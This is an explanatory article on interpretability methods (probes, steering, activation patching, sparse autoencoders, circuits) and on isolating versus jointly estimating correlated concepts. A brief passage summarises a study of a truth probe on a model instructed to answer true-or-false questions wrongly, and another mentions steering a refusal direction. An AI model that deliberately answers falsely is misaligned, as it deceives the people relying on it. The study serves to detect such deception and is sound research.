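# Whether interpretability methods must isolate one concept, and when they can explain several at once

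## How researchers look for a concept inside a network

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they turn an input into an output. Researchers spend much of their time looking for concepts. A concept here is a property that people can understand and that an input can have or a network can represent, such as positive sentiment or past tense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the word more broadly, to include units of information that have no human name, but notes that most research concerns concepts people readily understand.

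A study usually looks for one concept at a time, but ordinary text contains several. "The critics praised the film" is positive, in the past tense and in the active voice. A language model that represents all three has to encode them in the same set of numbers.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, i.e. a list of numbers of fixed length d. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that is already there. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector after ℓ layers is

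h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + … + (attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h_0 is the token's starting vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and position, written h from here on. By the later layers, the activation at "film" can contain information about "critics" and "praised" too, because attention heads have moved it there.

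### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The obvious place to look for a concept is a single neuron, one of the numbers inside an MLP. If a neuron were high on every positive sentence and close to zero on all others, a researcher could measure sentiment from that neuron alone. Some neurons come close to this, but many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated.

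A neuron can respond to more than one concept for a fairly harmless reason. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) start with two concepts in a two-dimensional space, each on one neuron's axis, and rotate both concept directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both concepts, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. A researcher can recover both concepts by looking along those directions instead of at individual neurons.

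Superposition is more troublesome. It means that a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. (A feature is a direction, a subspace or a learned unit that a method extracts from activations as a candidate for a concept.) A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap. Say feature j has strength f_j and direction w_j, and a researcher reads feature i along a direction v_i. The result is

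v_i·h = (v_i·w_i) f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v_i·w_j) f_j.

The first term is what the researcher wants, and the sum is interference from everything else. If the directions for positive sentiment and past tense overlapped, a sentiment reading at "praised" would partly measure tense.

Feature directions can overlap with little loss because most features are absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is present, the readings along the other two directions are minus half its strength, and a decoder that sets negative readings to zero recovers all three values exactly. When all three are present at equal strength, their vectors cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no features at all. Overlap therefore does little harm unless the concepts often occur together. Tense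 and voice occur in nearly every sentence, so training might keep their directions well apart, but this is a guess that the example doesn't prove.

### Probes and concept vectors

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a concept's label from activations. To build one for positive sentiment, a researcher collects sentences, labels each one as positive or not, runs them through the network, and records h at a chosen layer and position. The researcher then fits a vector of weights w and a number b so that

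score = w·h + b

is high for the positive sentences and low for the rest. The network itself stays as it was. Given "The critics praised the film", this probe returns one number about sentiment and nothing about tense, which would need its own labels and its own w.

However, several probes can read the same vector. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes three probes on one sentence vector, for the subject, the verb and the object, and all three reached high accuracy. Probes are limited more by their labels. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe can find only concepts that somebody has already defined precisely enough to build a dataset for.

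The weights w also give a direction in activation space. A direction that researchers take to stand for a concept is a concept vector, and there are other ways to get one. The simplest is to average the activations of the positive examples and subtract the average of the negative ones:

v = mean(h | positive) − mean(h | negative).

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) compared five methods of finding a sentiment direction, using template-based film reviews in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The probe's direction and the mean difference had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The two methods that agreed least had a similarity of 0.73, while a random direction had a similarity below 0.03 with all five. Results like this support the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that an activation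 is roughly a sum of concept directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present.

A stable direction can still leave out most of what changes when a concept changes. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a model describe 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four kinds of reader. They then subtracted the activation for each bad version from the activation for its good counterpart. Averaged over events, these differences pointed in almost the same direction whatever the tone or audience (median cosine 0.95 to 0.98 in versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma). For individual pairs, though, removing the shared direction left 83 to 91% of the difference's length, and part of the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience. A sentiment vector therefore describes the average difference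 well, but the difference within a particular pair fairly poorly.

### Steering and interchange interventions

Probes leave the network alone. Steering changes its activations along a feature or concept vector in order to change its behaviour. In the simplest version h becomes

h + αv,

where the number α sets how far to push and in which direction. With v as the sentiment vector and α negative, the researcher lets the model process "The critics praised the film" and checks whether its continuation turns sour. Tigges and colleagues did this with the opening of an enthusiastic film review. As they subtracted larger multiples of the vector, the continuations became more and more negative without falling apart completely. Someone who scores only the sentiment of such continuations will not notice if their tense has shifted too.

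Steering can also push activations to values that the network would never produce by itself. An interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching, instead uses values that the network produces on a real input. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines it as the output for a "base" input when chosen internal variables are set to the values they would take on a "source" input.

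1. Run the base input, "The critics praised the film. Overall the movie was very", and record how strongly the model prefers "good" to "bad" as the next word.
2. Run the source input, which has "hated" in place of "praised", and save the activation at a chosen layer and position.
3. Run the base input again, but put the saved activation in that place and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the new preference with the old one.

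If the preference moves towards "bad", the swapped activation carries information that the model uses to choose the word. The experiment does not test the effect of tense or voice, because both inputs have the same tense and voice. If the source were "The critics hate the film", the swap would introduce present tense as well as negative sentiment, and the researcher could not tell which one mattered.

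A narrower version replaces only the component along one direction. For a vector v of length 1,

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v.

Tigges and colleagues ran this swap on 460 pairs of film-review phrases in the model Pythia-1.4b. The mean-difference vector reversed the model's prediction in 17% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. A direction found by distributed alignment search, which trains it specifically to make such swaps work, reversed 54%. On their simple template reviews, the mean-difference vector reversed 82% and the trained direction 100%. A direction that controls sentiment almost perfectly in simple examples may therefore control it only about half the time, or much less, in sentences that people actually wrote.

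### Sparse autoencoders

With all of these tools the researcher picks the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such choice. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. An encoder turns h into a long list of feature strengths a, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation ĥ:

a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

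ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here σ is a nonlinear function, often one that sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖a‖₁.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the list a is typically 16 to 128 times as long as h, which gives features that share dimensions in superposition a chance to get separate entries.

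Each entry has its own direction in the decoder. Researchers name the entry afterwards, usually by looking at the texts on which it is most active. For the activation at "praised", an SAE would return a short list of active features, and researchers hope that one corresponds to approval and another to past-tense verbs. But the training objective doesn't refer to human concepts, so the features may not match them neatly. The reconstruction also loses information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when Gao and colleagues inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

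### Circuits

A concept vector or an SAE feature describes what an activation contains at some point in the network, but not how the information got there or what later layers do with it. To find that out, researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network's computation that is responsible for a given behaviour. They treat the network as a graph, with attention heads, MLPs or features as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. They choose a task and a set of contrasting inputs, then intervene on nodes and edges to see which ones affect the answer. Finally, they disable all the others and check whether the output stays roughly the same.

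Tigges and colleagues found a circuit of nine attention heads in GPT-2 small that completes short film reviews. Some heads detect sentiment at the adjective and the verb and write it to the position of the word "movie". Others read from all three positions and write the result to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. A similar search could start from "The critics praised the film" and the choice between "good" and "bad". Tense would need a different task, such as choosing between "was" and "is" in the next sentence, and that search might well find different heads. Zhang and colleagues stress that a circuit is always relative to a behaviour, a way of scoring it and a pair of contrasting inputs.

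### Decodable information and used information

Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations, and it is used if changing it changes the network's output. For example, the past tense of "praised" could be perfectly decodable at the word "film" but have no effect on whether the network chooses "good" or "bad".

High probe accuracy shows only that something can be decoded, and sometimes it shows less, because a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. To catch this, researchers train a second probe on random labels for the same words and see how well it does. To test whether the model uses what a probe decodes, Elazar and colleagues find the direction the probe relies on, delete it from the activations, and measure how much worse the model performs. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes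 both methods.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied the distinction to a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They split the activations into SAE features and ranked the features twice, by alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. When they chose features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12% against 8.5%, so the probe-only features may affect the answers more than the first results suggest. Still, the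 probe's weights were a poor guide to which features the model used.

A weak probe result also doesn't prove that an activation is irrelevant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations of the image patches that contained objects changed the model's answer, although probes could barely read the total count from those patches. In the final layers, probes read the count easily from the same patches, but swapping them had no effect. This is likely because the middle-layer patches hold only local information that the model hasn't yet added up, and by the final layers the model has already moved the total elsewhere.

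All of this becomes harder with several concepts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, observe that researchers typically evaluate features in isolation, and they built a dataset that labels every sentence for voice, tense, sentiment and domain together. In separate studies, a researcher might find a probe and a steering vector for sentiment and another pair for tense, each of which works well on its own test. The four together may still not explain what the network does with "The critics praised the film", because the sentiment probe may be picking up tense and the sentiment vector may change tense as well. Whether a method must isolate one concept to explain anything, and when it can explain several at once, depends partly on what is supposed to be isolated, which could be a label, a feature, an effect or a task.

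## What isolating a concept means and why it became usual practice

Researchers usually train a separate probe for each concept. Mueller and colleagues trained a yes-or-no probe for every value of every concept in their dataset, with separate probes for positive sentiment, negative sentiment and past tense. Working with one label at a time is the most common kind of isolation, but it describes only how a probe is trained, not what the finished probe responds to.

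A stricter requirement is that each feature respond to only one concept. An SAE feature for approval would meet this requirement if it activated strongly on approving sentences and weakly on all others, whatever their tense or voice.

Isolation can also describe an intervention's effects. An intervention isolates sentiment if it changes the sentiment of the output but not its tense, voice or subject matter. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) include this among the four requirements for interpretability methods in their benchmark, *RAVEL*. Researchers who study circuits isolate a single task. Barez and colleagues note that some studies narrow the task further and trace a circuit for a single prompt. In either case, the same attention heads might also contribute to tasks that nobody tested.

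### A feature that reads one concept and changes two

A method can isolate a concept in one of these ways and fail in another. Suppose that activations have only two dimensions, and that a network represents positive sentiment along u = (1, 0) and past tense along t = (0.6, 0.8). The two directions overlap. If s is the strength of positive sentiment and p the strength of past tense, the activation is

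h = s u + p t = (s + 0.6p, 0.8p).

Reading h along u gives s + 0.6p, which is partly a measurement of tense. But the direction r = (1, −0.75) gives

r·h = s + 0.6p − 0.6p = s.

A probe with weights r therefore reads sentiment perfectly and ignores tense, and a researcher could find it with sentiment labels alone, as long as the training sentences mix the two concepts well. If the researcher then steers by adding r to h, the activation becomes more positive but also moves well away from the past tense, because r is about 1.56u − 0.94t. To change sentiment alone, the researcher would have to add u, the direction that gave the contaminated reading.

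The training data matter too. If every positive sentence were in the past tense and every negative one in the present, a probe trained on a single label could not separate s from p, and its direction would probably track both.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical result about the mismatch between reading and steering. Park and colleagues showed that a suitable inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles) can reconcile the direction that measures a concept with the direction that changes it. In the example, the rule would have to make u and t perpendicular. However, the theory covers only a model's last layer, and most probing and steering happens in earlier layers. Mueller and colleagues found a similar mismatch in real models, where steering a feature that mostly tracked one concept often changed several.

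### Why researchers work on one concept at a time

Researchers usually isolate one concept partly because of how they make their data. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) describes concept directions as offsets between pairs of inputs that vary in only one concept, such as gender. If two sentences differ only in "praised" and "hated", the researcher doesn't need to label tense, because it is the same in both. Such pairs are an easy way to control for many things at once.

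Pairs that differ in only one concept are hard to find, though. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that a single pair of words can correspond to several concepts, and that many concepts take a phrase or a paragraph to express. Such pairs aren't always necessary, either. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) presents a method that learns from differences between paired activations even when several concepts change between the two inputs. The method cannot identify concepts that stay the same in every pair.

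Researchers who study circuits tend to isolate one concept because they need a single output measure, such as the model's preference for "good" over "bad". If they added a second measure for tense, one head might matter a lot for sentiment and another for tense, and they would have to decide how to weight the two measures before ranking the heads. Barez and colleagues add that most current methods find the computation behind a single token. Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is still hard to trace and summarise.

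The linear representation hypothesis gives a more theoretical reason for isolating concepts. If every concept has its own direction, it seems natural to look for the directions one by one. This is also convenient, because a researcher can measure a concept with a single projection and change it by adding a single vector. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The strong version has known counterexamples, while the weak version is very hard to refute because it allows for features that aren't represented as directions.

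Lee and colleagues counted 5 papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. Many of the papers they reviewed assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools but don't test it. They argue that a claim of linearity makes sense only for a specified model, layer, feature and dataset, so finding a sentiment direction in GPT-2 small is little evidence about whether Gemma has a single direction for tense.

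Even where the hypothesis holds, it is a weak reason to study concepts separately. If an activation is a sum of concept directions, all the concepts appear in the same equation, so the hypothesis supports estimating them together at least as well as it supports estimating them one at a time.

The last reason is that single concepts are easy to name and check. Researchers at Anthropic found an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they increased it, the model's output turned towards the bridge. Anyone can see whether a text is about the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature that combined approval, past tense and films would be much harder to name and test. But an easy test can make a result look more complete than it is. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests. Successful steering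 doesn't show that the direction is the only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

### Does a causal explanation require isolation?

The reasons so far are mostly about convenience. There is also an argument that isolation is essential to any causal explanation:

1. To explain a behaviour by a concept A, a researcher has to show that the network uses its representation of A, and not only that a probe can decode A.
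2. To show this, the researcher has to change A inside the network and see whether the behaviour changes.
3. If another concept B changes at the same time, B might be responsible for the result.
4. So the researcher has to change A while holding every other concept fixed.
5. So the method has to isolate A.

Most of the argument is sound. Probes do pick up information that networks don't use, and intervening is the direct way to find out whether a network uses it. The worry about B is also realistic, since a swap from "praised" to "hate" changes both sentiment and tense. Some definitions of a concept even require holding other things fixed. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) adopts a framework in which a concept is a causal variable whose value one can change while other factors stay the same.

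The conclusion is ambiguous because "isolate A" could mean that the intervention changes only A, or that the researcher can leave B out of the study. Under the first meaning, the intervention must hold B fixed, and someone has to check that it does. A researcher who steers sentiment and scores only sentiment hasn't checked whether tense also changed.

One possible reply is that matched inputs hold other factors fixed without anyone measuring them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, used this approach to study how models represent the days of the week, which lie roughly on a circle in activation space. They took short excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and made six more versions of each, changing only the final word. Across excerpts, the activations for any one weekday had a scatter of 0.65 times the circle's radius. Subtracting each excerpt's average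 over its seven versions reduced this to 0.23 times the radius. The subtraction removed whatever the preceding text had added equally to all seven days, so the researchers didn't need to identify it.

Matching can replace measurement only for the part of the input that stays the same. For example, changing "Monday" to "Saturday" also turns a working day into a weekend. Matching helps even less when a researcher edits an activation directly. In the two-dimensional example, no pair of sentences would reveal that adding r shifts the tense, so the researcher would have to measure tense as well.

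The value at which B stays fixed can matter too. Suppose that an output score depends on the strengths of two concepts as

Y = aA + bB + cAB.

Raising A by 1 raises Y by a when B is 0, and by a + c when B is 1. A study that uses only past-tense sentences measures the effect of sentiment in the past tense, and it overgeneralises if it reports this as the effect of sentiment in general.

The researcher doesn't even strictly need to hold B fixed. Suppose c is zero, so that the effects add, and the researcher has two interventions that both change B. One raises A and B by 1 each, and Y goes up by 5. The other raises A by 1 and lowers B by 1, and Y goes up by 1. Then a + b = 5 and a − b = 1, so a is 3 and b is 2, even though neither intervention changed one concept alone. This works only because the researcher knows how much each intervention changed A and B, and because the two interventions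 changed them in different proportions. If both had raised A and B equally, the researcher could find only the sum a + b. The method also requires that the effects add, or that the researcher has enough further interventions to estimate c.

Causal claims therefore need some way to control for other concepts. A perfectly selective intervention is one way, but measuring several concepts and separating their effects can also work.

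### What counts as one concept?

To change A and hold everything else fixed, a researcher has to know what counts as part of A. This is unclear when a concept has several values. In Mueller and colleagues' dataset, each sentence belongs to one of four domains: news, science, fantasy or other. Making a sentence more like news therefore makes it less like another domain, such as fantasy. That drop is a side effect if news and fantasy are separate concepts, but part of the intended change if they are values of one concept, domain. Mueller and colleagues train a separate probe for each value, but they treat domain as one concept when they score side effects, so they don't count changes in its other values.

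A concept like this may not have a direction. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) summarises work which found that a category corresponds to a polytope, typically a simplex, with one corner per value. The simplex is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four, so k values span k − 1 dimensions. The step from news to science then points in a different direction from the step from news to fantasy, so no single vector represents domain. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) adds that a linear classifier may separate all the values of a concept even when no consistent direction leads from one value to another.

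Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a statistical test for whether a feature with several dimensions is really several simpler features. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two parts, a and b, in one of two ways. Either the parts vary independently,

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b),

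or the feature is a mixture, which means roughly that a and b are never active together. Latitude and longitude are their example of independent parts. Their example of a mixture is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own coordinate. When no rotation splits a feature in either way, they call it irreducible and treat it as one feature, however many dimensions it has. This test can disagree with the polytope account. A simplex with one corner per domain would be a single categorical concept on that account, but Engels and colleagues' definition would break it up.

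Days of the week are their best-known example of a feature that doesn't seem to split into simpler ones. They grouped SAE features that pointed in similar directions, and in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B they found a group that arranged the seven days in calendar order around a circle. A position on a circle takes two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. These aren't independent, because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, and neither means much by itself. With Monday at angle zero, for example, the cosine is high from Sunday to Tuesday and lowest on Thursday and Friday.

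To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers trained a probe to read the position on the circle at the weekday's token, moved that position to another day, and set the rest of the activation at that token to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. Isolating the weekday therefore means isolating a plane, and a method that allows only one direction per concept would miss part of that plane.

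It is less clear what the rest of the circle represents. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very late" on a given day shifted the activation slightly towards the next day, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. They found the same small shifts, but phrases like "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size, and 99.8% of the variation between clock times lay outside the weekday plane. When they had the model predict the hour at which a train leaves, moving the activation halfway along the circle towards a neighbouring day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change outside the plane moved it by one to two hours. Time of day therefore looks like a separate concept, and the weekday looks like seven distinct states that lie in a circle. This weakens the case for irreducibility a little, since Engels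 and colleagues say that a continuous circle would have scored less like a mixture. However, the seven states share two dimensions, and neither dimension stands for a day.

A model may also convert one concept into another partway through a computation. The interpretability company Goodfire reports in *a geometric calculator* that when Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts that to February. If this is right, a researcher who looks for "month" in the middle of the computation will find a number, and might reasonably count it as a different concept.

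Human names for concepts can mislead in another way. Lee and colleagues describe a study of a small GPT model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to classify a piece as black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Probes trained to classify it as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99%. The colour of a piece follows from its owner and whose turn it is, so the information was still present. Someone who had tested only for colour could easily have concluded that the model represented the board poorly.

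Country and continent are hard to isolate from each other because of geography. A city's country entails its continent, as Huang and colleagues note, but not the other way round. A researcher can swap France for Spain and keep the continent, but cannot change the continent and keep the country, so no matched pair of true sentences could isolate continent from country. They are therefore not causally separable in the sense of *When Language Representations Interact*, which requires that changing one concept does not affect the distribution of the other.

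Inside a network, however, it might still be possible to change the continent without changing the country. If the network stores the two facts about Paris separately, an intervention could make it place Paris in Asia while still giving France as the country. If the network stores only the country and works out the continent in later layers, no intervention at the earlier layer can change the continent alone. The failure to isolate continent would then be a correct result about that layer. Huang and colleagues likewise treat inseparable attributes as evidence of how a model organises its knowledge.

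Sentiment and tense are easier to isolate, because neither entails the other. Even if nearly all the approving sentences in a dataset are in the past tense, a researcher can write some in the present. Mueller and colleagues note that a couple of examples in which one concept appears without the other are enough, in theory, to recover separate representations of the two.

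## Reading several correlated concepts from the same activations

Training ordinary linear probes for sentiment, tense and voice jointly, as one model with three outputs, gives the same probes as training each one separately, so it doesn't help to separate the concepts.

### Training linear probes together

Put the activations of n examples in a matrix X, with one row per example, and the labels for k concepts in a matrix Y, with one column per concept. A least-squares probe for all k concepts minimises

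‖XW − Y‖² = ‖Xw_1 − y_1‖² + … + ‖Xw_k − y_k‖²,

where w_j holds the weights for concept j and y_j holds its labels. Each w_j appears in only one term, so the tense labels cannot affect the sentiment weights. The solution is

W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.

When a researcher uses least squares to fit one linear probe for several concepts, the probe's weights for sentiment are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ times the sentiment labels, where X is the matrix of activations. A separate sentiment probe would have the same weights. This is also true if the researcher penalises large squared weights, or uses logistic regression with a separate yes-or-no output for each concept, because the total loss is still a sum of separate terms, one per concept.

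Researchers can therefore fit probes one concept at a time without getting a worse fit. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built four datasets of 8,296 to 15,350 examples, one each for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, and trained separate probes on each. The drawback is that the ambition examples have no labels for envy, so nobody can measure how often the two occur together in them, or correct for it.

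Joint training can make a difference only if something couples the probes. One option is to require that all k weight vectors be combinations of a smaller set of shared directions, so that the labels for one concept help determine the weights for the others. Another is to build known structure into the outputs. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) does this for the Othello model, whose 64 squares can each be in one of three states. Separate linear probes need 192 weight vectors of length 512, or 98,304 numbers. The structured probe builds each weight vector from one vector for the square and one for the state, which takes 56,582 numbers, and it matches the near-perfect accuracy of the separate probes. This is evidence that the 192 directions share a common structure, which could not be inferred from the accuracies of the separate probes.

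### Joint concept activation vectors

Another way to couple concepts is to penalise overlap between their vectors. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, did this for image models, where researchers call concept vectors concept activation vectors (CAVs). They added a term to the usual training loss:

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖².

The rows of C are the concept vectors, so CCᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair. If all the vectors were perpendicular, CCᵀ would equal the identity matrix I. When α is zero, the vectors train separately.

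Erogullari and colleagues applied this to 40 attributes of celebrity photographs. Under separate training, attributes that often occur together, such as smiling and high cheekbones, had vectors that pointed in similar directions. With the penalty, the vectors became almost perpendicular, and on average they still distinguished images with an attribute from images without it nearly as well as before. They did slightly better than separately trained vectors at small values of α, but their performance collapsed at large values. The effect also varied by concept, with "pale skin" becoming easier to detect and "young" becoming harder. In a model that generates faces, adding the original "necktie" vector also tended to add a moustache and glasses, which the new vector mostly avoided in the published examples.

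Perpendicular vectors are convenient but not necessarily correct. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the network represented sentiment and tense along directions with a cosine similarity of 0.6, so any perpendicular pair would get at least one of them wrong. The penalty also uses no information about which concept the shared part belongs to.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, doubt that such a penalty would do much for a handful of concepts. High-dimensional spaces contain a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so they expect that researchers would have to train many vectors together before the penalty narrowed the choice. They also trained Joint-CAVs. Each one represents a single concept but combines two training objectives, classifying images and matching the region that the object occupies. These vectors were hard to optimise reliably. Averaging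 two separately trained vectors gave higher accuracy than joint training (83.1% against 81.5%) and placed more of the positive evidence on the object (19.3% against 14.7%). An ordinary classifier probe, trained without the object's location, placed 16.1% there. Although each vector covered only one concept, the result is a reason not to assume that a joint objective will find a solution that does well on every goal it combines.

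### Probes that read a correlated concept

Correlated concepts cause a more basic problem, which more careful training can't fix. Suppose that two concepts a and b each equal +1 or −1 equally often and have a correlation of 0.6. The product ab is 1 when they agree and −1 when they don't, so

P(a = b) = (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8.

Now suppose that the network encodes a and doesn't encode b at all:

h = a v + noise,

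where v has length 1 and the noise is small. A probe for b can't do better than to read a, and this gives the right answer for 80% of examples. Chance is 50%, so the result looks like decent evidence that the network represents b. The usual control, a second probe trained on random labels, would not reveal the mistake, because the relationship between the activations and b is real. Training the probes for a and b together wouldn't help either. The least-squares weights for b are simply 0.6 times the weights for a.

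Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues deliberately trained probes for objects on images that didn't contain them. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as horses, they first trained an ordinary probe on an image model and collected 50 images that it wrongly classified as containing the object. They then trained a second probe to separate these mistakes from other images without the object. On average, the second probes still detected the real objects with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The directions of the two probes had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. Some of this similarity is built in, because the second probe's training images were selected using the first probe, which may have carried over part of the first probe's direction. But the visualisations also suggest that the ordinary probes rely on context. The car probe, for instance, seemed to respond to roads and vegetation.

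If researchers suspect that a probe is responding to a particular correlated concept, they can test this by changing only that concept. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) uses the example of reviews, where opinions of the food and the service tend to go together. A probe for opinion of the service should give a review the same score after someone edits only the opinion of the food. Two probes can be equally accurate on ordinary reviews and still differ on this test.

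### Regressing activations on concepts

The alternative is to turn the regression round and predict the activation from the concepts. In the example, let z be the component of h along v, which is approximately a, and fit

z = β_a a + β_b b + error.

Since z has a covariance of 1 with a and 0.6 with b, least squares requires

β_a + 0.6β_b = 1

0.6β_a + β_b = 0.6.

The solution is β_a = 1 and β_b = 0. β_b is 0 because, among examples with the same value of a, the activation doesn't depend on b. We can tell this from the 20% of examples on which a and b disagree.

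This regression also splits into separate regressions, one for each dimension of the activation, but each uses all the concepts as predictors. A probe predicts a single concept from all the dimensions, so it controls for other dimensions but not for other concepts.

This approach has two limits. First, as the correlation ρ rises, a and b disagree less often, and the variance of the estimated coefficients becomes 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be for uncorrelated concepts. That factor is about 1.6 at a correlation of 0.6 and about 10 at 0.95, and at a correlation of 1 nobody can separate the two concepts. Second, the regression has to include a. If the researcher leaves it out and regresses z on b alone, the coefficient on b is 0.6.

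Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, applied joint regression in a setting where the list was complete. They trained a small GPT-style transformer on artificial sentences of 32 tokens, each generated from a tree of 31 hidden variables, and regressed its activations on all 63 hidden variables and tokens at once. If an activation encodes only one token, a probe for that token's parent in the tree will still partly succeed because the two are correlated, but the parent's coefficient in the joint regression will be exactly zero. This follows from the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, under which a variable's coefficient depends only on the part of that variable the others can't predict. In the example with a and b, that part is b − 0.6a, which is uncorrelated with a. In the trained transformer, probes recovered 11 to 23% of a parent's variance wherever the activations encoded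 its children.

Cagnetta and Acevedo also found the opposite case. In the third layer, a probe could read one of the hidden variables almost perfectly, although that variable explained less than about 10% of the activation's variance. A joint regression measures how much of the activation a concept accounts for, and this can be small even when the concept is easy to read. A small share therefore doesn't show that the network ignores the concept.

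Their regression used 262,144 sentences with every variable known. With ordinary text or images, researchers have far fewer labels and no complete list.

### How ICON divides the variance

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this harder case in *ICON decomposition*. They study whether medical image models rely on shortcuts, such as the scanner that took the image, instead of signs of disease. ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts) divides the variance of a layer's activations among a list of concepts, including the outcome that the model should predict. A concept that only correlates with the outcome therefore has to compete with it for that variance.

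1. Put the activations in a matrix H and the concepts in a matrix C, and rescale every column to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Use partial least squares to find a weighting u of the activation dimensions and a weighting v of the concepts, each of length 1, that make the covariance of Hu and Cv as large as possible. Cv might be a mixture of sex, income and body mass index, for example, if these vary together and the activations follow them.
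3. Remove from H what Hu explains and from C what Cv explains, then look for the next pair in what remains. Stop when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
4. For each pair, rank the concepts by their squared weight in v. Add them in this order to a regression that predicts Hu, and credit each concept with the extra variance it explains.
5. Scale the credits by how much of the layer's variance each pair accounts for, and add them up for each concept.

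The result is a share for each concept, a share for the outcome, and an unexplained share, which sum to 1. Separate probes have no equivalent of the unexplained share, and ten probes can all score well even when a layer's activations mostly depend on something other than the ten concepts.

Rane and colleagues acknowledge that step 4 is a convention. Correlated concepts explain some of the same variance, and the data don't determine how to divide it between them. The choice of rule can matter a lot. The table returns to a and b, with a correlation of 0.6, a single activation dimension and no noise. It gives the shares that four rules would assign if the activation encoded only a, and if it encoded both equally.

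| Rule | Activation is a | Activation is a + b |
|---|---|---|
| Variance each concept explains alone (marginal R²) | a 100%, b 36% | a 80%, b 80% |
| Variance lost when the concept is removed (partial R²) | a 64%, b 0% | a 20%, b 20% |
| Average over all orders (Shapley R²) | a 82%, b 18% | a 50%, b 50% |
| Largest weight first (ICON) | a 100%, b 0% | 80% for one, 20% for the other |

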